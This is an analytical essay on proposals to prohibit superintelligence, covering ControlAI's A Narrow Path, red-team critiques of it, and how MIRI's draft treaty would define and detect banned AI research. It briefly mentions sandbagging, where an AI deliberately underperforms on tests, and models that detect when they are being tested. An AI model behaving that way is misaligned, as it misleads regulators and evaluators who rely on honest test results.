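Complying with the rule would also be more disruptive now than when ControlAI proposed it. In their 2026 essay *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour say that developers already use AI for most software development tasks. If that is true of AI companies too, a strict ban would now require them to give up their current way of working, whereas in 2024 it would mainly have stopped them from adopting it. Some later proposals on automated AI research try to avoid this problem by restricting only certain activities or levels of automation.

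The wording in the briefs makes the boundary less clear. It bars AI systems from improving or creating other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" makes found systems the main case but not the only one, so the rule might also cover AI that people wrote by hand. "Those" could refer to the systems doing the improving or to the systems being improved. This matters for a common tool, a hand-written program that automatically tries thousands of settings for a neural network and keeps the best. A person wrote the program, but the neural network it improves is a found system, so whether the tool is banned depends on which systems "those" refers to.

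The American edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* contains a drafting error that reverses a rule. As written, it would forbid developing an AI system unless its makers *cannot* produce a robust safety case. ControlAI's submission to the government states the rule correctly, so the intention is clear.

### Outside reviewers test the plan

In June 2025 Apart Research, an organisation that runs short AI safety research events, held a hackathon to "red-team" *A Narrow Path*, which means looking for ways the plan could fail or ways to get around it. Entrants wrote up their findings within a few days, and reviewers commented on them. The event produced individual critiques but no joint verdict on the plan.

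One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson, reviewed all six Phase 0 policies. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces his summary. He began by correcting vague definitions, and he judged the policies on AI capabilities to be technically unsound. He also thought that the licensing scheme was unfair, that the plan did not prepare for rare and extreme events, and that the treaty gave states too little reason to sign.

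Giftson's remedies are stricter than the plan's. He would begin oversight at the factories that make the chips and halt the development of general AI systems until the tools for analysing them have caught up. Even with these changes, he did not think anyone could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer agreed that the incentives were weak and praised him for raising "sandbagging", in which an AI system deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging is a serious problem for rules that ban capabilities, because a regulator who relies on tests may approve a system that is hiding its abilities.

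Another participant doubted that China's political system could produce the kind of national regulator *A Narrow Path* relies on, one with "adequate independence from political decision-making". Central government, local government and companies can all put pressure on a Chinese regulator. The participant's examples include a failed attempt to regulate the power industry independently in the early 2000s and the cancelled stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group in 2020. An AI regulator might follow the treaty at first, then give way in small steps, under-reporting one training run and overlooking a suspicious test result on another, until a laboratory was close to superintelligence.

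Local officials in China could undermine the restrictions even if the national regulator was sincere about enforcing them. The central government rewards these officials for growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company in their province. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting air pollution and switching off monitors, and stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors. The comparison may overstate the danger for AI, since China has far fewer frontier laboratories than polluting factories and the central government already knows where they are.

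The participant also found ways for a company to avoid the compute thresholds. It could train several models that each stayed below the limit, then merge them into a stronger one. It could also let a model do more computation while answering questions, which improves the answers without adding to training compute. Better algorithms are also making the thresholds a poorer guide to how capable a model is. The participant pointed to the Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were approaching the performance of much larger Western models despite using far less training compute.

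To address the problem of independence, the participant suggested copying China's civil nuclear industry, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work alongside two Chinese bodies. Both bodies sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party, so neither is independent, but the foreign inspectors can check their technical work. Under a similar treaty, the test for a regulator would be whether it is competent and whether outsiders can verify its reports.

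That advice would be useful outside China too. ControlAI suggests that the American regulator fund itself through fees from the companies it oversees, as the US Food and Drug Administration does. An agency that depends on an industry's fees may become reluctant to shut part of that industry down. The participant thought the United States and its leading laboratories might currently be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China.

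The hardest problem the participant raised was that a government's interests change. China has reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but less once it can make its own. The United States, which already leads, may see little reason to sign. *A Narrow Path* leaves the risk of a country breaking away to Phase 1, after the first controls are in place, but the participant wanted rewards and penalties from the start. These might include access to advanced chips, a share in the profits of safe AI, and trade restrictions on countries that stayed out.

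### Prohibiting superintelligence and regulating its precursors

By 2026 politicians and campaigners in the United States were debating a ban on new data centres. ControlAI opposed both the ban and the rival policy of deregulating AI to speed it up. Leahy and Alfour argue that a country should ban superintelligence itself, alone if necessary. They want what goes into building it to be regulated and monitored under an international agreement.

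A Narrow Path defines "precursors" broadly, as all the tools, technologies, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing superintelligence, including chips and today's AI models. Precursors have many other uses, in war, biology, mathematics and programming, so a country that gave them up alone would become weaker. According to the plan, however, superintelligence is a danger to whoever builds it, so a country loses nothing by giving it up first.

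Their first objection to a data-centre ban, which critics had also made to ControlAI's own plan, is that companies will spend the money on better algorithms instead, and existing data centres will then be able to run more and more powerful systems. The essay's example is GPT-2, from 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that it may have cost about $43,000 to train at the time, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73.

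That is a 590-fold fall, or about 2.5-fold a year over seven years, partly because hardware got cheaper. If computing speed per dollar rose 1.3-fold a year, the figure Barnett cites, better methods account for the remaining 1.9-fold or so a year. That rate is towards the low end of published estimates, but it would still cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 25 in five years, even if no new data centres were built.

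Companies could also move abroad, for example to the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese companies could carry on as before, including Alibaba, which Leahy and Alfour say openly pursues superintelligence. A ban in one country would then be "unilateral disarmament" in the hope that rivals would do the same. Leahy and Alfour propose agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, and that let members inspect one another. This partly answers the complaint about incentives, because no government would have to act first. Governments would punish violations with export controls, sanctions or tariffs, and the essay asserts a right of self-defence against any country that pursues superintelligence.

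The essay is less clear about research. Its list of precursors includes "techniques", so on a plain reading governments should regulate and monitor new algorithms too. Leahy and Alfour also complain that American companies give away strategic assets by publishing key techniques in scientific papers, and say nobody would let Lockheed Martin publish critical details of the F-35 fighter. But when they discuss what regulating precursors would cost, they consider only computing power and existing AI systems. They propose no rule on publishing algorithms and no permit for developing them. ControlAI later drafted a bill for the UK Parliament that would put its prohibition into law.

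## Which research MIRI's draft treaty would ban

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the search for better algorithms even when people do the work themselves, which ControlAI's plan would allow. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor runs above 10^22, and make countries declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Article VIII would limit research so that better methods do not weaken these other limits. MIRI has published two versions of Article VIII, one of which covers considerably more research than the other.

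### The two texts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the older text. It accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. The draft lists five kinds of "Restricted Research". The broadest is any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models, if it would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Article II defines these methods to include a model's architecture, its training algorithms, and the selection and generation of its training data, but not techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts.

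The book draft sets no minimum size for an improvement, so a training trick that saved 1% of the compute would count as Restricted Research. The draft also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, in which programs learn from data. A logician who wrote reasoning software by hand would therefore be doing Restricted Research, even if they weren't trying to build superintelligence.

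In November 2025, MIRI's governance team narrowed the article to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. The new text exempts most applied work.

| Type of research | Book draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Any gain in capability or efficiency | Significant gains in capability toward superintelligence, or dramatic cuts in compute |
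| Training spread over many sites | All such methods | Methods that would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities |
| Training on small or ordinary hardware | Methods suited to consumer or widely available hardware | Methods designed specifically to evade the compute thresholds |
| AI other than machine learning | All of it | Only what would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification |
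| AI chips | Better designs and better manufacturing | The same |
| Applied research | No exemption | Exempt unless it advances general abilities toward ASI levels |

The November text is broader than the book draft in one respect, because regulators could restrict research that it doesn't list. It states a general test and then lists what Restricted Research "includes". The book draft restricts only research that meets at least one of five conditions, so other research is allowed until somebody changes the list.

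The general test also fits badly with the part of the list that covers every advance in chip manufacturing. An engineer who raised a chip factory's output by 1% could argue that this does not materially advance anyone toward superintelligence. A regulator could reply that the size of the gain does not matter, because chip manufacturing is on the list.

The drafters' notes on the November article describe a ban closer to the one in the book draft. According to the notes, a prohibition would have to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including advances in pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). When Scher and colleagues announced the agreement, they too wrote that it would in effect halt all work at the frontier of general AI capabilities. The word "all" is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on words like "materially",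 "significantly" and "dramatically".

The 2026 conference version of the paper does not resolve this, because it omits the appendix with the treaty articles and refers readers to the full November paper. Scher and colleagues made small changes to their explanation, such as replacing "banning" with "prohibiting" in one heading, but kept the argument. MIRI's plain-language summary of the agreement also quotes the November wording, so that remains the current text.

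### Controlled and Banned Research

The treaty would divide Restricted Research into Controlled Research and Banned Research. Controlled Research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and open it to international reviewers. Banned Research, which the November text calls "prohibited", could not continue, and governments would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. Officials in the Research Controls division of the new body that administers the treaty would assign each activity to a category.

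Neither text sets out how these officials should decide, so Article VIII does not itself ban any particular line of research. A company could keep developing a new training method under supervision if the officials classed it as Controlled, but the same work could become a crime if they classed it as Banned. Scher thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026).

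The division can also change the boundary when conditions change or when a researcher, company or government asks. The drafters expect this to happen often, since any list of methods goes out of date. A footnote to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* gives the example of AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016, whose development does not fit neatly into the stages of training that developers use today.

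The biggest political difference between the two texts is who controls the boundary. In the book draft, the head of the treaty's agency can change it at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. If they cannot agree within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. With the minimum attendance of ten, six votes would be enough, so the United States or China could lose a vote on what its own laboratories may study.

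The November text also lets the agency's head make emergency changes for 30 days. But the agency's council begins with only the United States and China, which decide unanimously, and MIRI notes that either can veto the technical body's decisions. This makes the treaty easier for both governments to accept, and it also lets each protect its own companies. If a Chinese laboratory led in a promising technique, China could refuse to extend an emergency ban on it, and the ban would end after 30 days.

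In both texts, Article IX, on enforcement, requires governments to punish people for conducting Restricted Research, which literally includes the Controlled Research that the treaty allows. This looks like a drafting slip. Scher uses "restricted research" for the banned kind alone, and the term was probably meant that way in Article IX too.

Two governments that disagreed about whether a research programme was legal would also disagree about whether one had grounds to attack the other. The If Anyone Builds It draft lists violations of Article VIII among the grounds for "Protective Actions", such as cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and except in emergencies countries would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions and visa bans. A country would also need credible evidence that the other side's activities were aimed at superintelligence,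 so an unregistered university project should not lead to war.

### Funding, teaching and publishing

Both texts forbid countries from assisting, encouraging or sharing Banned Research. Examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, and supplying restricted tools or chips. The drafters made the list broad to stop projects from escaping the rules by splitting their work between countries. Their notes describe a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop its own part of the work.

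The clause binds governments, so it is unclear whether it restricts private teachers and publishers. A separate paragraph obliges governments to prevent Banned Research by anyone in their territory, but it doesn't mention teaching or publishing the results. On a narrow reading, a government could comply by withdrawing grants and closing courses at state universities. On a broader reading, it would also have to punish a private journal that published the results, which in the United States would raise the issue of prior restraint.

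The clause also does not address knowledge that existed before the treaty. Officials would very likely ban the transformer if it were invented after the treaty took effect, yet thousands of lecturers already teach it. MIRI presumably does not want to remove existing research from libraries. Scher suggests that inspectors who review training code should accept methods that were already known, which implies that people may continue to use and discuss them. Neither version of Article VIII contains a rule allowing this.

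The drafters suggest that countries could restrict publication and funding first, then research more widely. They reason that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so measures that make a field socially unacceptable would have a large effect. Scher guesses that once governments made frontier research illegal, total effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

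Limits on publication and grants alone would probably achieve much less than that, because they would mainly affect universities and developers who release their models openly. The leading companies pay for their own research and often keep the results secret already. A publication rule would still slow the spread of their methods to smaller groups, which matters because small hidden clusters are the main risk the treaty addresses.

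### Three pieces of research

Suppose a university team finds a faster attention method that cuts the compute needed to train a language model by 20%. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares the words of a passage with one another, and in the standard design the compute it needs grows with the square of the passage's length. The team's work is Restricted Research under the book draft, because attention is part of a model's architecture and any gain in efficiency counts. The work might not be restricted if the method only sped up finished models, because Article II excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, although Article VIII mentions efficiency in the "use" of AI.

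The November text covers only methods that would "dramatically" reduce the compute needed or significantly raise capability. The transformer, with an estimated 7.2-fold reduction, would surely qualify, and mixture-of-experts, with a twofold or threefold reduction, might. A 20% reduction probably would not, but five of them together reduce the compute needed about threefold, which is a year of progress by MIRI's estimate. If regulators judged each paper separately, they could allow a good deal of the progress the treaty is meant to stop.

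The team would also have trouble knowing in advance whether its project was legal. Scher acknowledges that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Even after the experiment, a regulator who saw only a small test could class a major discovery as a minor improvement, because some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones.

If a hospital trains an existing type of network to find tumours in scans, the November text permits and even encourages the work, because it names medical diagnosis as an example. The book draft has no such exemption, but the hospital would not need one, because it has not improved the methods behind frontier models. The training run would also need no approval if it used less than 10^22 FLOP.

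The answer changes if the hospital's engineers invent a way to train the network on a tenth as many scans. Their purpose is medical, but a chatbot company might be able to use the same method to train models that learn more from the same amount of text. The exemption covers applied research only when it does not advance general abilities toward superintelligence, and nobody may know whether a technique does that until someone tries it elsewhere. The Google team that introduced the transformer, which chatbots now use, tested it mainly on translation, an application as specific as reading scans.

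The third example is a paper on distributed training, which here means training a single model on clusters in different places, linked by ordinary internet connections. MIRI worries that a developer could use many clusters of fewer than 16 H100s, each legal and unmonitored, for a run that would normally need a large data centre. The book draft restricts all distributed methods. Read literally, that would include the routine techniques companies use to divide a model between chips in the same building.

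The November text restricts distributed methods that would make it possible to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. That clause would not cover a method for coordinating 100,000 chips in one data centre, though the method might still count as a significant gain in capability. A method for training a small model on people's phones without their data leaving the phone is harder to classify. Its developers would have no interest in superintelligence, but their main problem, training with little communication between machines, is one a hidden project would also face.

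Even research meant to protect the treaty could come under suspicion. In May 2026 MIRI published a paper on whether distributed training undermines limits on compute, and a realistic study of that question has to discuss which methods might work. Scher says his work on verification could serve as a guide for people trying to evade it. Controlled is the sensible category for such papers, but the Research Controls division would decide.

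Safety research has the same problem on a larger scale, because neither version of Article VIII exempts it, even though MIRI's treaty is meant to give this research more time. The book draft would restrict any safety technique that also made models more capable. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only after safety researchers had spent years building a record of solving the problem of controlling AI.

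### Outcome, intent or activity

The problems with these examples come partly from MIRI's wording and partly from the difficulty of defining dangerous research. A law could define it by its possible outcomes, by the researchers' intent, or by a list of forbidden activities.

Hernandez (2025), a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, argues against the first approach in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking. Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez objects that a law has to apply before the harm occurs, and that nobody would be left to enforce a rule defined by extinction.

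She wants the law to apply to earlier and more measurable steps, whatever the developer intended. Under European data protection law, for example, regulators can already fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. She points out that nuclear agreements rely on specific quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, rather than banning "weapons that might end humanity". For AI, she suggests thresholds based on what a system can do, such as copying itself without help or systematically deceiving people, though she offers these only as illustrations.

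Hernandez wrote a few days after the book came out and had not yet read it. Her criticism applies to some parts of MIRI's treaty much more than to others. The book draft defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The articles on training and chips use numbers of operations and chips, and never require anyone to test for that ability. One reader replied to Hernandez that most proposed bans already rely on compute or chip limits, and she conceded that her claim had probably been too broad.

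Article VIII has no such numbers. To decide whether a method would "materially advance toward ASI", an official has to estimate how much closer it brings the world to something nobody has built. Hernandez's thresholds would not help much, because they apply to systems that a regulator can test, not to research proposals. A treaty could define "dramatically" with a number, for example by restricting any method that halves the compute needed to reach a standard score. But someone would have to run the method to measure the reduction, and that run might itself be research the treaty forbids.

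Another reader doubted that precise lists work any better. He cited the former American ban on assault weapons, which he said singled out rifles largely for their military appearance and left more powerful hunting rifles on sale. He preferred a list of forbidden activities with a general rule against any newly discovered route to superintelligence, which is close to what MIRI wrote in November. Hernandez replied that this is how such a ban fails, because company lawyers have the job of finding a way around the written text. She compared the likely result to corporate tax avoidance, in which companies stay within the law but defeat most of its purpose.

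*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), an essay by TsviBT, makes the case for using intent. He asks how a government could most directly forbid research that aims to create programs more capable in general than humanity. A law might make it illegal to pay someone under a job description that mentions building AGI, or to conspire to build it. Courts routinely judge states of mind. Whether a killing is murder, for example, can depend on what the killer intended and believed. Similarly, a company that openly hired engineers to build a nuclear bomb would have a weak defense if it said it had only done theory so far.

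A rule based on intent would clearly allow two of the three examples, the hospital and the university team that wanted better translation software. The rule would mostly affect companies that announce superintelligence as their goal, but those companies could stop announcing it. TsviBT anticipates that a developer might claim to be building only a general scientific assistant that thinks well but does not act on its own.

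The deeper objection is that an algorithm works equally well regardless of who discovered it or why. If a team with harmless aims publishes a method that cuts the compute needed tenfold, every hidden project benefits. One reader of TsviBT's essay thought that all AI research makes AGI easier, in which case there may be no harmless category to protect. TsviBT replies that even an imperfect ban can slow a field down, because researchers generally want to publish their ideas and do work that their society regards as good or at least neutral.

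Hernandez accepts that courts can cope with vague definitions of ordinary crimes, because a mistaken verdict does not end civilisation and the threat of prison deters people from coming close to breaking the law. She expects an AGI ban to be product regulation enforced with fines, which would give companies every reason to go as far as the law allows. Her argument is therefore weaker against a treaty that led to prison sentences, as Scher thinks MIRI's might.

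MIRI's drafters mostly avoid making rules depend on intent, with a few exceptions. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so prosecutors would not have to prove it. A footnote suggests that countries might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence at everyone else's expense. The treaty contains no such presumption for research. It does require countries to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, which makes sense only if a result can be dangerous regardless of the discoverer's intent.

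### The missing definition

Scher and colleagues would ban some research because, they argue, limits on training runs would not be enough by themselves. They say they are describing what it would take to prevent superintelligence and take no pleasure in the conclusion. They hope the effect on other fields can be negligible, but concede that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within AI.

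How much governments need the restrictions depends on how long they want to hold AI back. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. A short pause might therefore be possible without them, and perhaps a longer one if a compute cap itself slowed algorithmic progress, as Forethought expects.

When the November agreement came out, TsviBT summed up Article VIII as creating a committee to decide what counts as AGI research and ban it. He was glad somebody had made a serious attempt, but worried that the committee would face constant pressure to allow more research and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it had not. He offered several possible tests, which he called bad ideas meant to prompt better ones.

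One of his tests would require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and would reject tasks as broad as predicting text. The transformer might have passed this test, since translation is a specific task. Another test would ban any system that worked well when other researchers copied it into a different field. This test would have banned the transformer, but only after others had seen it. It might also ban the hospital's tumour detector, because the standard types of neural network work in many fields.

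A member of MIRI's team replied that they did not have good answers about what the details of Article VIII should be. He thought it reasonably likely that he would spend a couple of months on this as his next big project.

Later work has addressed other questions. In June 2026 MIRI published Scher's paper on how governments could verify limits on research, which treats the choice of which research to limit as outside its scope. Barnett's paper from the same month also sets aside exactly which research to limit. As of September 2026, neither MIRI's list of research papers nor its blog included anything on where the boundary should lie, though the blog had posts on compute thresholds, secret projects and countries outside the treaty.

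Scher's paper comes closest to proposing a definition in its discussion of training data. He thinks improvements in data may be hard to define and classify, and suggests simpler rules that a treaty could use instead. The treaty could limit how much AI-generated text developers train on, specify which models may generate it, or restrict the subjects it covers. An inspector could at least try to check these rules without judging how close a technique brings anyone to superintelligence. The rules would also cover a major source of AI progress that the November version of Article VIII does not name.

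## How MIRI's draft treaty would detect banned research

MIRI wrote its treaty for governments that distrust each other, so each would want evidence that the others had stopped the research that Article VIII bans. Article IX describes how they might get that evidence, with help from the whistleblower rules in Article X and the training rules in Article IV. In his 2025 talk, Scher called detecting banned research one of the plan's weak points. He described MIRI's list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach" and said he wasn't sure it would all work.

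### Why research is harder to check than chips

Chips are physical objects that use a lot of power. Scher says one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. He also guesses that only about three factories make the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips as they leave the factory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

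Testing a new training method may take very little hardware. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, which use about as much power as eight homes. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The relevant knowledge is also already spread across private companies, so governments can't contain it by guarding a few state laboratories.

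Recognising banned research would also be harder than counting chips. An inspector would have to understand a piece of code and decide whether it is banned, even though the legal boundary is unsettled.

Researchers usually write down their ideas and keep records of their experiments, which a search could uncover. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team trying to advance the frontier would eventually want more chips, and getting them would make the team easier to notice.

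### What Article IX requires

Each country would have an agency keep in touch with researchers who work close to the banned areas and explain which research the treaty restricts. The agency would also punish violations, and countries would have to pass any laws this required. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set for disclosing nuclear secrets.

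The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. If hospital engineers found a way to train a tumour detector on a tenth as many scans, for example, they could report it through this channel, and officials would then try to stop the method from spreading. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from the US Department of Energy's incident-reporting system and from federal instructions for handling leaks of classified information.

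Article IX does not promise immunity to people who use this channel. A researcher who isn't sure officials would believe the discovery was accidental might not report it. Governments might hesitate too, because they would have to share the reports with the Research Controls division, where every member country has a representative. If the reports included technical details, sharing them could spread the methods the channel is meant to contain.

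The Research Controls division would develop the international checks. Article IX of the November text suggests that American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in neighbouring fields. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials could also track where these people work. The earlier draft, published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gave the interviews to an international agency and also included monitoring people's "whereabouts", a word the November text drops.

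Article IX also suggests placing full-time auditors in high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to do frontier research. In Scher's example, OpenAI gives up frontier training and works only on products, and auditors stay in the building to verify this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Those inspectors check that a known machine is running safely, whereas auditors at an AI company would be looking for banned research among employees who still write AI code every day.

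Scher's 2026 paper proposes having an AI system read a company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so human auditors would not need to see trade secrets. Somebody would still have to make sure that the system had read everything and had not been tricked. The paper lists 28 possible measures, some of them much simpler. For instance, five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that their company was doing no banned research. That would be cheap, but Scher doesn't expect it to work against a highly competent adversary.

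### Approved methods for monitored training

Article IV would let inspectors avoid some of the hardest judgements about research. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine all the code and data. They would check that the code used only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist", which the treaty's technical body would write and update.

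Under this rule, an inspector only has to check whether a method is on the list, not decide whether it would "materially advance toward ASI". Scher and colleagues would treat an unapproved method as evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

The rule would also make a secret discovery less useful, because its owners could not use it in any monitored data centre, and these should include all the largest ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, this could remove much of the discovery's benefit. But the list would not affect training on chips that inspectors don't know about, or declared runs below 10^22 FLOP.

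The treaty would also burden some developers doing harmless work. A company that invented a better way to train self-driving cars would have to wait for approval before using it in a larger training run. The technical body could make exceptions for fields such as self-driving vehicles and medicine, but it would then have to examine new methods after all.

Officials could also test the finished models. If models improved while training compute stayed the same, somebody might have found a better method. Scher cautions that such tests can only show where to investigate further, because researchers are bad at predicting how capable a model should be and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

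### Whistleblowers and inspections

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. Article X would protect employees, suppliers, public officials and anyone else who gave credible information about a violation in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. Employers could not dismiss or blacklist them, governments could not prosecute them for the disclosure, and non-disclosure agreements would not bind them. Member countries would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and help them travel safely.

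Scher and colleagues hope that some people inside a secret project would be afraid of superintelligence. They note that the treaties behind nuclear inspections contain no explicit protection for informants. They cite two American laws as precedents for asylum. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

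The treaty doesn't promise whistleblowers money. MIRI's notes say governments could pay them, but this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Scher's later paper is more favorable to paying them. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would probably never pay a fine, so the treaty would need another source of money for rewards.

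A credible report could lead to a "challenge inspection", in which the suspected country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year. The United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block inspections of its own laboratories. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanied the book, would let a majority of the larger council order one. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has ever requested one.

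The November text partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China run their own intelligence operations against violations, and neither could veto the other's. It also forbids countries from hiding activities from satellites and other remote monitoring. In practice, the two governments would probably rely on their own spies to check on each other.

### How many people a ban has to reach

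Scher and colleagues argue that verification is feasible partly because few people can do frontier research. The table gives their estimates of the number of people in each group, along with a rough calculation of the work needed to interview everyone in each group once a year, assuming 250 working days.

| Group | MIRI's estimate | Basis | Interviews per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | Common belief, and one laboratory head's guess of under 150 | 1 to 4 |
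| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up | 20 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance | 280 |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff of ten companies, 896,000 in total | 4,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI platforms, students and programmers | 40,000 for every 10 million people |

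The figure of 5,000 starts with the number of people companies credited for particular models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 544 for three Chinese models, or 2,708 in total. Anthropic and xAI do not publish comparable lists, so Scher and colleagues roughly doubled the total to allow for them and other companies. Three months earlier, Scher had put the number at 1,000 or 2,000. Both figures are rough because a list of contributors to one model can leave out colleagues on other projects and include people who do no research.

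The smallest estimate comes partly from David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who guessed that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with an enormous computing budget to build a frontier model. Few people can run such a large training project, but the treaty's chip limits would already prevent those projects. Inventing a method that works on eight chips takes different skills, which more people probably have.

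For the largest group, MIRI cites 8 million users of Hugging Face, 4.8 million students of a popular machine learning course, and about 47 million professional software developers. Most of these people could not advance frontier AI research, and interviewing them all would be impractical.

The ban would apply to everyone, but Article IX would monitor only people who used to do restricted research or now work in "adjacent areas". That description clearly covers most of the 5,000 and, read broadly, many of the 70,000 conference attendees. Scher's 2026 paper treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate.

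Officials who kept lists of a few thousand researchers and followed their careers would have a fair chance of noticing a secret government project that worked like today's AI companies, because it would probably need some of those companies' staff. But an entirely new approach to AI might come from someone who isn't on the lists. The lists would also go out of date during a halt that lasted decades, as experienced researchers retired and students entered neighbouring fields.

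### Soviet scientists and nuclear inspectors

Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment. The centre grew out of an American programme to secure weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union. From 1994, it gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work and kept them in contact with scientists abroad, so that they had less reason to sell their skills to another weapons programme.

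The centre is a better precedent for helping researchers than for monitoring them. Soviet scientists needed work after their state collapsed, whereas today's AI researchers have well-paid jobs in a growing industry, which the treaty would end. MIRI's notes mention incentives for people who lose their jobs, but Article IX includes none. Such incentives might be affordable. For example, paying each of the 5,000 company researchers $1 million a year would cost $5 billion annually, while Scher put Nvidia's stock market value alone at $4 trillion in 2025.

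MIRI's other main precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a model agreement from 1997, IAEA inspectors can look for undeclared nuclear material and interview the people who run a site. They can also measure and account for uranium and plutonium, which helps them check the answers they get. An interviewer who asked an AI researcher about the past year's work would often have no comparable evidence to check the answers against.

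The IAEA's record is also mixed. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2021), the agency found a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 and in 1993 began a two-year effort to strengthen its inspections. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty long before, so membership and routine inspections had not prevented the programme. In later cases in North Korea and Iran, the agency acted partly on intelligence from governments, which supports MIRI's decision to rely on national intelligence services.

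Scher himself has listed other differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most AI. People generally agree that nuclear weapons are dangerous but disagree about AI, and the same improvements that might make AI dangerous also make it more useful. He thinks one difference favours a treaty, because building a nuclear weapon gives a country an advantage over its rivals, while building a misaligned superintelligence would destroy that country along with everyone else. That would give governments a reason to comply even when they could avoid detection, but only if they shared MIRI's view of the danger.

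### Small teams

Scher and colleagues concede that a small project might escape notice. They expect a determined intelligence service to detect efforts with many researchers and chips. But they say work on a different kind of AI might need only a few people and commonly available hardware.

They mainly reply that legal restrictions would still slow these people down. Investors would withdraw, and a team working in secret could not publish its results or recruit openly. Scher thinks academics and others with few resources would make progress slowly, if at all, unless they found a fundamentally new approach.

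That argument is persuasive for research on language models, where progress has come from many people and large experiments. It is weaker for the brain-like learning method that Byrnes thinks a small team might discover, because such a team might not need other researchers or a data centre. Whistleblowing is also less likely to help, since a group of three or four committed people may include nobody who wants to report the others. Scher and colleagues say that verifying research controls will take continuing effort and revision, and they don't claim to have solved this problem.

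### Surveillance and the abuse of power

A government that tracks scientists, questions them and punishes forbidden work could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, and they list the tracking of researchers among the parts a government could misuse.

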